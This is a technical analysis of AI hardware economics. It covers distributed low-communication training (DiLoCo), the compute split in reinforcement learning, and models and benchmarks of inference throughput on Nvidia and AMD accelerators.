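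DeepSeek is the clearest reported case of a Chinese developer dividing training and inference between two kinds of chip. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed to complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site. The sources blamed unstable hardware, slow links between chips and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working on Ascend for inference.

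This evidence covers one company at one time, and Ascend chips can train large models. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei's engineers trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation. That utilisation is respectable for a mixture-of-experts model, but Huawei presumably understood its chips better than any customer did.

It is also hard to know which chips a Chinese developer has. Epoch AI bases its estimates of Nvidia chips in China on sales of the H20, H800 and A800 and on what Nvidia discloses about its revenue there. It doesn't explicitly model smuggled chips.

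### Training across distant sites

The best evidence against a strict one-site limit comes from methods that exchange data less often. The best known is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works like this:

1. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
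2. The site sends out the total change in its weights over those steps.
3. A second optimiser averages the changes from all sites and applies them with momentum, which means that it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier updates.
4. Every site receives the new weights and starts again.

The amount of data falls by a factor of H. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments at different times, so the link carries a steady flow instead of occasional bursts, and it shortens each value to 4 bits. One exchange for a 1-trillion-parameter model is then 0.5 TB, which takes 13 minutes to send over a 5 Gbps link. In the Kimi K2 example, about 24 steps take that long, so sites that exchanged each fragment every 24 steps or more could keep training while the data travelled.

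The copies drift apart between exchanges, and rounding the updates adds errors. Reddy trained a tiny network through simulated fibre links and found that 5 bits per value raised the final error by 0.4% and 4 bits by 1.8%. In longer runs, 4 bits raised the error by 86%, but this penalty disappeared when the central optimiser applied the same rounded update that the sites received. For a language model with 70 million parameters, even 1 bit was enough early in training. How much precision a large model needs late in training is still unknown.

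Google's latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also removes most of the waiting. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups of chips are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and leaves out any that have failed. In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues, eight such groups with 1.2 million chips in total did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for the synchronous run. For models of up to 9 billion parameters, test scores were about the same as with ordinary training.

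The method also lets a developer combine different chips. Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on two types of TPU that run at different speeds, and added artificial delays to widen the gap. The chips did useful work 84% of the time when every group had to wait for the slowest, and 100% of the time without the waiting. The model's scores were similar either way. They also added chips for part of a run, as a company might do at night when fewer customers use its models. With four times the usual number of chips for half of the computation, training took 62% of its normal time, compared with 80% for the conventional method.

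*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a blog post about the same work, describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for the conventional method.

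Runs over the open internet have used larger models, though with far fewer chips. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable hardware could help train. Its test results are broadly competitive with those of centrally trained models of similar size. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of Kimi K2's pretraining. Each participant had to hold the whole model, and so needed a server with eight B200s.

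Orion-100B, which has 100 billion parameters, seems to be the largest model trained this way so far. According to Cruz's *Orion-100B*, the developers split each of three copies of the model over 16 A100s at five American data centres, so no two neighbouring parts shared a fast link. They compressed the data passing between the parts by a factor of 64, and the median upload speed was only 0.86 Gbps. The chips trained about 65% as fast as they would have in one place. They also spent 18% of the time combining their weights, so the overall speed was a little over half that of an ordinary cluster.

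Cruz expects less frequent exchanges to recover most of that 18%. But the developers stopped the run after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so the run shows only that the system works. It processed 9,000 tokens per second, and at that speed, training the model on 20 tokens per parameter would take seven years.

Google's experiments matter more for world capacity than training runs over the internet do, because a few large companies own most of the chips and can afford good links between their sites. Such a company could probably already pretrain a model across several of its sites, using conventional methods if it has enough fibre and something like Decoupled DiLoCo if it doesn't. It is less certain that the second approach would preserve quality at a trillion parameters, because Google's published tests stop at about 1% of that size.

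### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, so the machines that do it can work separately as long as they regularly receive new weights. Sending the weights of a 1-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits over a 5 Gbps link takes 13 minutes. The text the machines send back is only a few bytes per token.

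Generation may not seem to be the larger job, since it takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token and the update takes 6. But chips usually reach a much lower utilisation when they write text, and developers throw away many of the attempts. If g is the number of tokens generated for each token used in an update, the ratio of chip time is

**generation time / update time = (2 × g / uᵢ) / (6 / uₜ)**

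If chips run at 5% utilisation when generating text and 30% when updating the model, and the developer discards half of the text (g = 2), generation takes four times as much chip time as the updates, or 80% of the total. If the developer used all of the text, generation would take two-thirds of the total. These inputs are assumptions, but one real system came out close to the first case.

That system trained INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its developer, Prime Intellect, updated the weights on one central cluster while outside contributors generated text on their own GPUs over the internet. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that generation used about 4.5 times as much compute as training. Sending out 62 GB of new weights took about 14 minutes, and producing each batch took roughly 20 to 30 minutes. The central cluster didn't have to wait for either, because it trained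 the model on text from slightly older versions.

Weaker chips can be a good choice for generation even when money is the only concern. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) describes software that assigns generation and updates to different types of GPU. On models of up to 14 billion parameters, a mixed cluster running this software trained up to 1.5 times as fast as a uniform cluster with the same budget. The H20, which has a large memory but slow arithmetic, is well suited to the generation role in such a cluster.

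A developer can spread the work only so far. Every generating machine still has to hold the model, so the memory limits on inference apply too. Text from an outdated model is also less useful for training, which becomes a problem when a task takes hours. A developer with plenty of good chips may not find spreading the work worth the trouble. For Kimi K2, Moonshot alternated between generation and training on the same GPUs, and could pass all 1 trillion parameters from one to the other in under 30 seconds.

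Reinforcement learning's share of training varies widely. DeepSeek reported that in 2025 the largely reinforcement-learning post-training of its V3.2 model cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. The same year, xAI reported that its Grok 4 model used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

### How many chips can run a model for each one that can train it?

At the end of 2025, about 9 million of the 16 million H100e in operation had enough memory to serve Kimi K3 by the strict test. The largest site had 470,000 H100e, so about 19 times as many chips could run such a model as could pretrain it in one run at a single site. If OpenAI had combined all of its 1.7 million H100e in one run, the ratio would have been about 5.

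Finnveden imagined a single training run on a quarter of the world's compute, which would have taken nearly seven sites the size of Colossus 2 in late 2026. If only 3.7% of the chips in that example could train the model, but a quarter could run it, the model would have 4 trillion parameters instead of 11 trillion, and output would be about 58 million tokens per second instead of 22 million.

For reinforcement learning, the ratio is much lower. If generation takes 80% of the chip time, a site with 470,000 H100e that only updates the weights can support another 1.9 million H100e doing generation elsewhere. That is more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, so a developer would run out of chips before it ran out of suitable sites.

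## How do computing speed and memory bandwidth set tokens per second?

An Nvidia GB200 rack can do enough 4-bit arithmetic to process 11 million Kimi K2.6 tokens per second, assuming 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. In Epoch AI's May 2026 timing model, the same rack generates at most about 670,000 tokens per second, or about 400,000 after correcting for losses in real benchmarks. Most of the gap between 11 million and 670,000 comes from input, because users in the model send eight tokens for every one they receive and the chips have to process those too. How close the rack gets to its maximum depends on how many users share it and whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth runs out first.

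The rack's 72 chips together do 720 quadrillion operations per second at 4 bits and about half as many at 8 bits. They read 576 TB per second from memory. Epoch AI assumes 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, and requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

### Timing each stage

The model's main rule is that each stage takes as long as its computing or its memory traffic, whichever is longer. This is reasonable because a chip can load the next layer's weights while it calculates the current layer. B below is the batch size.

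In prefill, multiplying 8,000 tokens by the active weights takes 0.7 milliseconds per user. Attention comes on top. Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers with 64 attention heads each, according to NVIDIA (2026), and each head works with keys and values of 128 numbers. For every earlier token it looks at, a token therefore needs 2 × (128 + 128) × 64 × 61, or about 2 million, operations. If each of the 8,000 tokens looks at 8,000 others, that adds 0.36 ms at 8-bit speed. The sum is 1.07 ms, which Epoch AI rounds to 1. (A token really looks only at the text before it, which halves the attention and gives 0.9 ms.)

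The memory traffic in prefill is small. The rack reads the 500 GB of weights once for the whole batch, which takes 0.9 ms, and writes 280 MB of cache per user, which takes 0.0005 ms.

- Prefill computing: 1B ms
- Prefill memory: 0.9 + 0.0005B ms

With one user, computing and reading memory take about the same time. With a hundred users, computing takes a hundred times as long but reading memory takes hardly any longer, so computing speed limits prefill.

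During decode, the chips read the weights again for every token. Reading 500 GB of weights a thousand times takes 868 ms, regardless of the number of users. Each pass also reads every user's cache, which adds 0.5 ms per user over the whole answer. The arithmetic takes less time, at about 0.1 ms per user for the weights and 0.2 ms per user for attention, which uses compressed vectors of 512 numbers during decode.

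- Decode computing: 0.3B ms
- Decode memory: 868 + 0.5B ms

Reading from memory takes longer than the arithmetic at every batch size. The gap is wider for a mixture-of-experts model, because a large batch needs nearly all the weights while each token uses only 3% of them. If we count only the weights, the rack would have to serve almost 10,000 users at once before the arithmetic took as long as the reading. With a model that used all its weights for every token, it would have to serve only about 310.

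Epoch AI gives two values for the decode computing time. It derives 0.3B ms, which the calculation above supports, but uses 0.5B ms when it adds up the stages. The total below also uses 0.5B ms, to match the published result. With 0.3B ms, the rack's maximum would be 770,000 tokens per second instead of 670,000.

### Combining the stages

Prefill leaves memory bandwidth idle and decode leaves arithmetic idle, so operators run them together. In a technique called chunked prefill, the rack writes answers for one batch while it uses its spare arithmetic to read the next batch's inputs in pieces. The time for a full cycle is then the larger of the two totals:

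**cycle time = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) ms**

Each cycle produces 1,000 tokens for each of B users.

| Users (B) | Computing (ms) | Memory (ms) | Output (tokens per second) | Speed per user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 300 | 450 | 1,019 | 294,000 | 980 |
| 600 | 900 | 1,169 | 513,000 | 860 |
| 870 | 1,305 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 3,000 | 4,500 | 2,369 | 667,000 | 220 |
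| 19,000 | 28,500 | 10,369 | 667,000 | 35 |

Up to about 870 users, adding a user barely slows the others, because they all share each reading of the weights. Beyond that, arithmetic limits total output to 667,000 tokens per second, so each new user only slows down the others.

The formula underestimates tokens per second for very small batches, because a few users don't need all of Kimi's experts and the rack can skip the rest. By about a hundred users, nearly every expert is in use.

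It also slightly overstates the overlap. The chips can mix tokens from both stages in one multiplication by the weights, but attention needs separate calculations for each user's cache. Epoch AI includes this in its detailed figures and finds that the effect is small for 8,000 tokens and larger for long texts.

Memory capacity limits B, the number of users served at once. A server with eight H100s would need almost 500 users to reach its arithmetic limit on these requests, but after loading Kimi's weights, and with realistic allowances for overhead, it has room for only about 90. By the same method, it would then write about 4,600 tokens per second, less than a quarter of its arithmetic limit.

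### Too little bandwidth

The crossover at 870 users follows from a general formula. If reading the weights takes W ms per cycle, and each user adds c ms of computing and m ms of memory traffic, then

**users needed to reach the arithmetic limit = W / (c − m)**

With W = 869, c = 1.5 and m = 0.5, compute becomes the limit at a batch size of 869. If c is no larger than m, memory is the limit at every batch size.

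If the rack keeps its computing speed but loses some memory bandwidth, both memory terms grow in proportion. The last column of the table covers only cases where every user gets at least 35 tokens per second, Epoch AI's minimum for acceptable service.

| Bandwidth | Memory time (ms) | Users needed to reach the arithmetic limit | Output with unlimited users | Output at 35 tokens per second per user |
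|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 869 + 0.5B | 870 | 667,000 | 667,000 |
| Half | 1,738 + 1.0B | 3,500 | 667,000 | 667,000 |
| 40% | 2,173 + 1.25B | 8,700 | 667,000 | 667,000 |
| One-third | 2,607 + 1.5B | Never reached | 667,000 | 606,000 |
| One-quarter | 3,476 + 2.0B | Never reached | 500,000 | 439,000 |
| One-tenth | 8,690 + 5.0B | Never reached | 200,000 | 139,000 |

A rack with half the bandwidth therefore loses no output if it serves four times as many users and has enough memory for their caches. Below a third of the original bandwidth, output falls in proportion to bandwidth, and faster arithmetic would not raise it.

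The same thing happens if a chip designer speeds up the arithmetic and leaves the memory alone. Doubling the rack's arithmetic speed would double its maximum output but raise the number of users needed to reach it to 3,500. Raising the speed beyond three times its current level would add no further output. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Nvidia increased arithmetic speed more than bandwidth between the A100 and the H100, so bandwidth limits a larger share of decode on the H100.

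An operator can also run the two stages on different chips. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (Pandey, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the newest GPUs for prefill and older or specialised ones for decode. A chip with weak arithmetic but good bandwidth could then be useful for decode, even though it would do badly if it had to run both stages.

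The ratio of prefill chips to decode chips is hard to choose because the best one depends on how many tokens users send and receive. On a server with eight H100s running a small Llama model, using one chip for prefill worked best when users sent 1,024 tokens and received 2,048, while using six worked best when they sent 32,768 and received 256. Pandey and colleagues calculate that an operator who fixed one ratio for all requests would lose 41–43% of the possible output in the worst case.

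### When the input is already in the cache

The timing model treats every request as new, but at each step an agent resends a long history with a little text added. If the history's KV cache is still in memory, the rack can skip most of the prefill.

If 90% of the 8,000 input tokens are in the cache, prefill computing drops from 1B to 0.1B ms. Decode doesn't change, because the model still has to attend to the whole text for each new token. The cycle now takes the larger of 0.6B ms for computing and 869 + 0.5B ms for memory. The rack therefore needs 8,700 users to reach its arithmetic limit, up from 870 without caching. It also needs at least 83% of its normal bandwidth to reach that limit with any number of users, up from a third. Its maximum output rises to 1.7 million tokens per second.

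If the decode term is 0.3B instead of 0.5B, computing takes only 0.4B ms, and memory is the limit at every batch size.

Real coding agents are more extreme than this example. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. The median step had about 119,000 tokens in the cache, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. Claude Code and Codex run on closed models, but we can use the timing model to estimate how long such a step would take with Kimi K2.6. The table gives the time that each user adds on the GB200 rack, excluding the time to read the weights, which all users share.

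| Step | Tokens in cache | New input | Output | Computing per user | Memory per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median step, nothing in the cache | 0 | 119,875 | 214 | 51 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Median step | 119,000 | 875 | 214 | 1.3 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Average step | 147,000 | 6,600 | 523 | 6–8 ms | 5 ms |

Without a cache, the speed of processing long inputs depends almost entirely on computing speed, because the computation for attention in prefill grows with the square of the input length. Epoch AI finds that at 25,000 tokens the rack reaches its arithmetic limit with 130 users. With a cache, the median step needs about a fortieth as much computing time, and memory access takes slightly longer than computing.

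This explains how Epoch AI can write both that longer inputs increase computing demands faster than memory demands and that software agents are more limited by memory. The first statement fits new text, and the second fits text the model has already read.

The average step uses a lot of both. It has over seven times as much uncached input as the median step, mainly because the cache sometimes misses. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache, but misses caused 3.8 times as much prefill as new text did. Most misses came after a person had stopped to read and type, when the provider had often already deleted the cache. More memory for old caches would therefore also reduce arithmetic.

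Compressed attention also makes decode unusually heavy on arithmetic. In an ordinary model, only a few heads share each key and value, so a chip does perhaps a dozen operations for each byte of cache it reads. In Kimi K2.6, all 64 heads use the same compressed vector, so the chip does about 230 operations per byte. The GB200 rack can do 625 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so long-context decode uses more than a third of the rack's arithmetic capacity even when memory bandwidth limits its speed.

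### From 670,000 to 400,000

So far, every chip has worked at its advertised speed without ever waiting. Epoch AI corrected for this with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6, on various Nvidia systems. It adjusted three numbers until the model's predictions came as close as possible to the measured times:

- Chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed.
- They reach 30% of their peak memory bandwidth.
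- Every step has a fixed delay of 5 ms.

Before the correction, the model overestimated the benchmark results fivefold on average, though by less for the runs with the highest output. After it, the estimate for the GB200 rack fell from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. (Elsewhere Epoch AI gives the uncorrected figure as 610,000. Both are below 667,000 because they come from a more detailed calculation, which includes speculative decoding.)

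The corrected estimate is close to 65% of the uncorrected one, because a rack with enough users is limited by arithmetic. But the other two corrections greatly raise the number of users it takes to get there. Putting all three into the simple formula gives these results:

| Users | Output before correction | Output after correction | Speed per user after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 12,000 | 124 |
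| 870 | 667,000 | 93,000 | 107 |
| 3,000 | 667,000 | 233,000 | 78 |
| 10,000 | 667,000 | 356,000 | 36 |

With the correction, the rack reaches its arithmetic limit at about 4,500 users instead of 870. It could previously lose two-thirds of its bandwidth and still reach that limit, but now it can lose only a little over a quarter. Real systems are therefore more sensitive to a mismatch between computing speed and memory bandwidth than their specifications suggest.

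The 30% probably has little to do with the memory itself. Pandey and colleagues measured memory speeds of 3.13 TB per second on an H100 and 7.4 TB per second on a GB300, over 90% of the advertised values. Epoch AI's model has no separate term for traffic between chips, so the 30% has to include the effect of that traffic.

Pandey and colleagues also tested the basic rule, that a stage takes the longer of its computing and memory times, against hundreds of measured steps. On GB300s, the uncorrected rule missed the true time by an average of 58% for prefill and 56% for decode. If a prediction is 58% too short, the real step takes 2.4 times as long as predicted. The rule is off in prefill because attention runs below peak speed, and in decode with small batches because fixed costs take up most of the time. The main processor alone took 1.5 to 10.9 ms to prepare a step on the GB300 system, so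 Epoch AI's figure of 5 ms seems realistic.

Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 tokens per second may still be too high. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per chip in an April 2026 test with requests of about the same size. That figure must include input tokens, since the 2,048 users in the test couldn't have received that many at 23 tokens per second each. About a ninth of the tokens, or 1,400 per second, would be output. At that rate, a full 72-chip rack would generate about 100,000 tokens per second, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate.

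Part of the difference comes from software, because the test didn't use speculative decoding. The test also used fewer chips than a full rack, as did all the large runs behind the calibration. The 400,000 figure is best read as what a well-tuned rack with plenty of users could reach, not what operators were getting in spring 2026.

These results also give inference utilisation, uᵢ in the general formula. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each input and output token, the rack uses 32% of its 4-bit peak when it produces 400,000 output tokens per second, and 8% when it produces 100,000.

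### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of each pass over the large model's weights by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens. The large model processes the proposed tokens in parallel, as in prefill, and calculates its own probability for each. It always accepts a token if this probability is at least as high as the draft model's, and otherwise accepts it only some of the time. When it rejects a token, it generates a replacement and discards the proposed tokens that follow.

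Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, notes that this procedure gives the same distribution of texts as the large model writing alone, so users lose no quality. If the large model accepts each guess with probability α, and the draft model makes γ guesses, then on average

**tokens per pass = (1 − αᵞ) / (1 − α)**

Erdil estimated that α is between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. With α = 0.8 and four guesses, each pass yields 2.95 tokens. This is close to the threefold decoding speed-up that Epoch AI attributes to the best implementations.

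Speculative decoding does not speed up prefill, so the gain for a whole request is smaller than the gain for decoding alone. Epoch AI estimates that whole requests run 1.6 to 2 times faster. The simple model gives similar numbers if prefill and decode take turns. With 870 users, the two stages take 2,174 ms without speculative decoding and 1,305 ms with it, a speedup of 1.7 times. With 400 users, the speedup is 1.9 times.

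When the stages overlap, the gain from speculative decoding depends on the number of users. By the corrected formula, speculative decoding raises the rack's output from 93,000 to about 220,000 tokens per second with 870 users, but hardly changes it with 10,000. With 10,000 users, arithmetic limits output, and speculative decoding adds arithmetic because the large model also has to process the guesses it rejects. Processing four guesses for every three tokens kept increases decode arithmetic by about a third.

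Speculative decoding is therefore most valuable to operators who promise their users high speeds. If each user must get 100 tokens per second, the corrected rack can generate about 126,000 tokens per second without speculative decoding and 320,000 with it.

Speculative decoding can also change whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits speed on long texts. Each reading of the cache now serves four guesses, so Kimi's attention does about 900 operations per byte instead of 230. The rack can do only 625 in the time it takes to read a byte. This is probably why Erdil, who assumes speculative decoding, finds that arithmetic often becomes the limit from about 10,000 tokens in models with compressed attention, while memory bandwidth always remains the limit for long texts in the Llama models.

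### Speed for one user

Epoch AI's fixed delay of 5 ms covers everything that happens between calculations. Erdil models these delays in more detail:

**time per token = communication and start-up delays + max(memory time, computing time)**

The chips that share a model have to exchange and combine their results about four times in every layer, and they can't start the next calculation until each exchange is finished. On H100s, starting each calculation takes about 4 microseconds and starting each exchange takes about 7. In a model with 61 layers, these delays add up to 2.6 ms per token before any data has moved. Even with infinitely fast memory and arithmetic, they would limit a single user to about 380 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

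Adding chips makes a model faster only up to a point, after which it gets slower. Each chip has fewer weights to read, but more chips have to exchange results. Erdil calculates that DeepSeek-V3 reaches its highest speed, 215 tokens per second, on just 14 H100s.

For the same reason, faster memory helps a single user surprisingly little. In a simplified version of the model, the shortest possible time per token is inversely proportional to the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth saves about 20%. Groq's inference chips had up to 80 TB per second of bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100. The cube root of 24 gives an expected speedup of 2.9 times, and Erdil found that Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia chips. The cube-root relationship applies to short texts and to the speed of one answer. The rack's total output can still rise in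 proportion to bandwidth when memory is the limit.

Software can remove some of the delay. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe TileRT, a program that compiles all of decode into one continuous calculation, so the chips don't have to start thousands of separate ones. On a server with eight B200s, it generated 494 tokens per second for a single user of GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, compared with 136 for the best conventional software at the same precision. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the server could have generated about 1,500. But TileRT serves only one user at a time, which leaves nearly all of the server's arithmetic capacity unused.

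Increasing the speed for each user therefore reduces the total output for all users. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. In the ideal timing model, this trade-off occurs only when each user gets more than about 770 tokens per second. In real systems it also occurs at ordinary speeds, mostly because the delays in each step take the same time however few users share the step.

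The effect on cost is just as large. In Erdil's model, with each H100 at $2 per hour, DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 per million tokens when 247 users get 116 tokens per second each. At the maximum of 215 tokens per second, the 14 chips serve one user, and a million tokens cost about $36, over thirty times as much.

Many customers will pay for some extra speed. Erdil compared the model with the prices and speeds of real services in 2024 and found that the best fit came when the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of its speed. A token that arrives twice as fast would be worth about eight times as much. If that is even roughly right, companies have good reason to run their chips well below maximum output.

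## How much does token output differ between chips of similar peak speed?

Nvidia's GB300 and AMD's MI355X have almost the same peak 8-bit speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Yet in a June 2026 test with coding agents, the GB300 served about 26 times as many agents per megawatt. An H200, with 40% of a GB300's peak speed, served a fortieth as many agents per chip. Part of these gaps comes from hardware that the H100e measure doesn't count, mainly the fast links in a 72-chip rack. Another large part comes from software, which engineers can improve within months.

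### Counting agents

Both results come from the benchmark introduced in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions and adds simulated agents until the system misses a target for speed or waiting time. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the sessions show three open models trying to resolve issues in public code repositories. A session can have up to 200 turns, and inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of 27,000. After each tool call, the agent pauses for as long as a real tool might take, typically about a second.

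Operators may use the techniques they would use with real customers, such as keeping old caches, speculative decoding and separate chips for prefill and decode. The launch results are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at three levels of service:

| Speed for each agent | Longest wait for the first token |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 10 seconds |
| 60 tokens per second | 5 seconds |
| 180 tokens per second | 3 seconds |

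Three-quarters of requests have to reach the speed, and 95% have to meet the waiting time.

The GB300 served 57.5 agents per chip and the H200 served 1.4. That is 4,140 agents for a full GB300 rack and 11 for a server with eight H200s. The GB300 served 41 times as many agents per chip, although its 8-bit peak is only about 2.5 times as high. To account for this difference in the general formula for tokens per second, the GB300's utilisation uᵢ would have to be about 16 times the H200's.

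The gap is smaller per unit of power. At the 20-token target, Forkast, a trade publication, gives 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 rack, about 20 times the H200's figure. If the counts per chip are for the same target, each GB300 drew about 630 watts and each H200 about 300, less than half of its 700-watt limit. The H200s were probably waiting for data much of the time. (These figures include only the accelerators and their memory, so a real data centre would serve fewer agents per megawatt.)

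Forkast's figure for the MI355X is 3,551 agents per megawatt, even lower than the H200's. Hardware can't plausibly explain that, because the MI355X has 2.5 times the H200's peak speed and twice its memory. NVIDIA submitted the GB300 setup itself, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 and MI355X setups. Artificial Analysis warned that both might have more room for improvement and said that software for this model on AMD chips was still at an early stage. The factor of 41 therefore comes from comparing a setup tuned by the chip's maker with one that wasn't.

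### Where the factor of 41 comes from

The table compares a GB300 in a rack with an H200 in a server, using standard specifications. The row for cache memory assumes that one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes 800 GB, or half a byte for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters.

| Property | GB300 relative to H200 |
|---|---|
| Peak speed at 8 bits | 2.5× |
| Peak speed at the shortest format each chip can multiply | 7.6× |
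| Memory per chip | 2.0× |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 1.7× |
| Chips in one scale-up domain | 9× |
| Memory per chip left for caches | 7× |
| Agents per chip | 41× |

These advantages overlap, so multiplying the rows would count some of them twice.

The GB300 can multiply 4-bit numbers directly. An H200 can store 4-bit weights but must convert them to a longer format before using them, so its arithmetic is no faster than at 8 bits. The difference matters most during prefill.

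A large domain also leaves more memory for users. Eight H200s have 328 GB left after loading the weights, or 41 GB each, while a rack that holds one copy of the weights has 276 GB left per chip. But memory capacity probably did not limit the H200 server to 11 agents. The difference in cache size that Quilici and colleagues measured between B200 and B300 servers suggests that DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs roughly 40 KB per token, so 11 agents with the longest inputs would need about 60 GB of the 328 GB available.

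The time it takes to read the weights is a more likely limit. If the chips reach 30% of their peak bandwidth and lose 5 ms per step, as in Epoch AI's corrected timing model, eight H200s take about 74 ms to read all the model's weights. Each agent then gets 13 tokens per second, which is below even the lowest target. A GB300 rack has fifteen times the bandwidth and takes about 10 ms to read the same weights, so each agent gets about 100 tokens per second. The rack can therefore serve thousands of agents before the speed falls to 20 tokens per second.

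An H200 server can still meet the target with a few agents, because so few agents don't use all of the model's experts at once. Speculative decoding also helps. If it tripled the speed, the server would reach about 40 tokens per second even while reading every expert, and should manage many more than 11 agents. The calculation that explains why racks do well therefore also suggests that the H200 result was low partly because of software.

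### What "up to 80 times" means

SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark replays Claude Code sessions with different numbers of users and plots each system's total output against the speed for each user. It has no pass mark. Quilici and colleagues built it from 393 of their company's own sessions, removing the private content but keeping the pattern of repeated text. The inputs are up to a million tokens long, much longer than in AA-AgentPerf.

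NVIDIA calculates from the results that a GB300 rack delivers up to 15 times as much throughput per megawatt as an H200 server on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3. The DeepSeek figure is close to AA-AgentPerf's factor of 20 for the same model, although NVIDIA counts provisioned power instead of the power the accelerators draw.

"Up to" means that NVIDIA picked the speed per user at which the newer system's advantage was largest. On GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, SemiAnalysis measured that output per MI355X fell from 17,397 tokens per second when each user got 82 tokens per second to 8,075 at 145 and 4,423 at 208. An older chip's output falls at lower speeds per user. Near the chip's top speed, its output is close to zero, so almost any newer chip looks many times better. Beyond that speed, the ratio is meaningless because the older chip can't run that fast. On Kimi K3,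 the GB300 rack reaches about 215 tokens per second per user, well past the H200's range.

The H200 does much better when serving few users. Quilici and colleagues found that in that case it was competitive per dollar with the B200 and the MI355X on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it fell behind with more users, when its memory ran short.

At high speeds per user, a software change can produce as large a gain as a new chip. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) summarises SemiAnalysis' results from February. At 150 tokens per second per user, a form of speculative decoding cut the cost on the same GB300 hardware from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, a factor of 21. The results also show a difference of up to 100 times between Blackwell racks and a well-tuned H100 system. In a preview of its next rack, Vera Rubin, NVIDIA claims up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt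 at 160 tokens per second per user, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result.

### Does the jump from 15 to 80 come from a model that no longer fits?

An H200 server has 1,128 GB of memory, which is enough for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 800 GB of weights but not for Kimi K3's 1.49 TB. An operator has to split K3 across at least two H200 servers, and each chip can typically send only about 50 GB per second between servers, compared with 900 GB per second within one. A GB300 rack has plenty of room for either model.

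This may not account for the whole jump. NVIDIA says only that its advantage grows with model size, and credits both the rack's links and better software. Quilici and colleagues blame Hopper's poor results on untuned software as well as K3's size. They say Hopper needs custom code for a model split over 32 chips, or four servers, to serve K3 at high speed.

Results for smaller models give this explanation some support. On MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion parameters, single B200 and B300 servers outperform Nvidia's racks per dollar. The model fits easily on one of these servers, so the rack's extra links help less, while the rack still costs more. Software also accounts for part of the gap, because the program that assigns requests to chips had become a bottleneck in the racks.

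But the gap doesn't always grow with model size. In an older test with fixed inputs of 8,000 tokens, NVIDIA reports a gap of up to 40 times on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and fits in an H200 server even at 8 bits. That is larger than the gap on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is more than twice the size. Running the 2.5-bit version of K3 on a single H200 server would better test whether splitting the model causes the jump. If the gap shrank to about 15 times, splitting would account for most of it.

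### How much software can change

AgentX shows how quickly chip rankings can change. Until 21 August 2026, the MI355X performed about as well per dollar as the B200 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Then engineers from Nvidia and the company Inferact improved vLLM, and the B200 performed better per dollar. On Kimi K3, the MI355X running AMD's own serving software performed better per dollar than a GB300 rack running vLLM, but only when requests took 40 to 60 seconds to finish.

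The 26-fold gap between the GB300 and the MI355X in June is therefore a poor guide to what AMD's chips can do. SemiAnalysis' later *Agentic Inference Costs* reports that, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 50 tokens per second per user, tokens cost 48% more on the MI355X than on the B200, and 10% more on the B300 than on the B200. That comparison uses cost instead of power and has no result for the GB300 rack, so it doesn't replace the 26-fold figure, but a 48% difference is much more plausible for chips with similar specifications.

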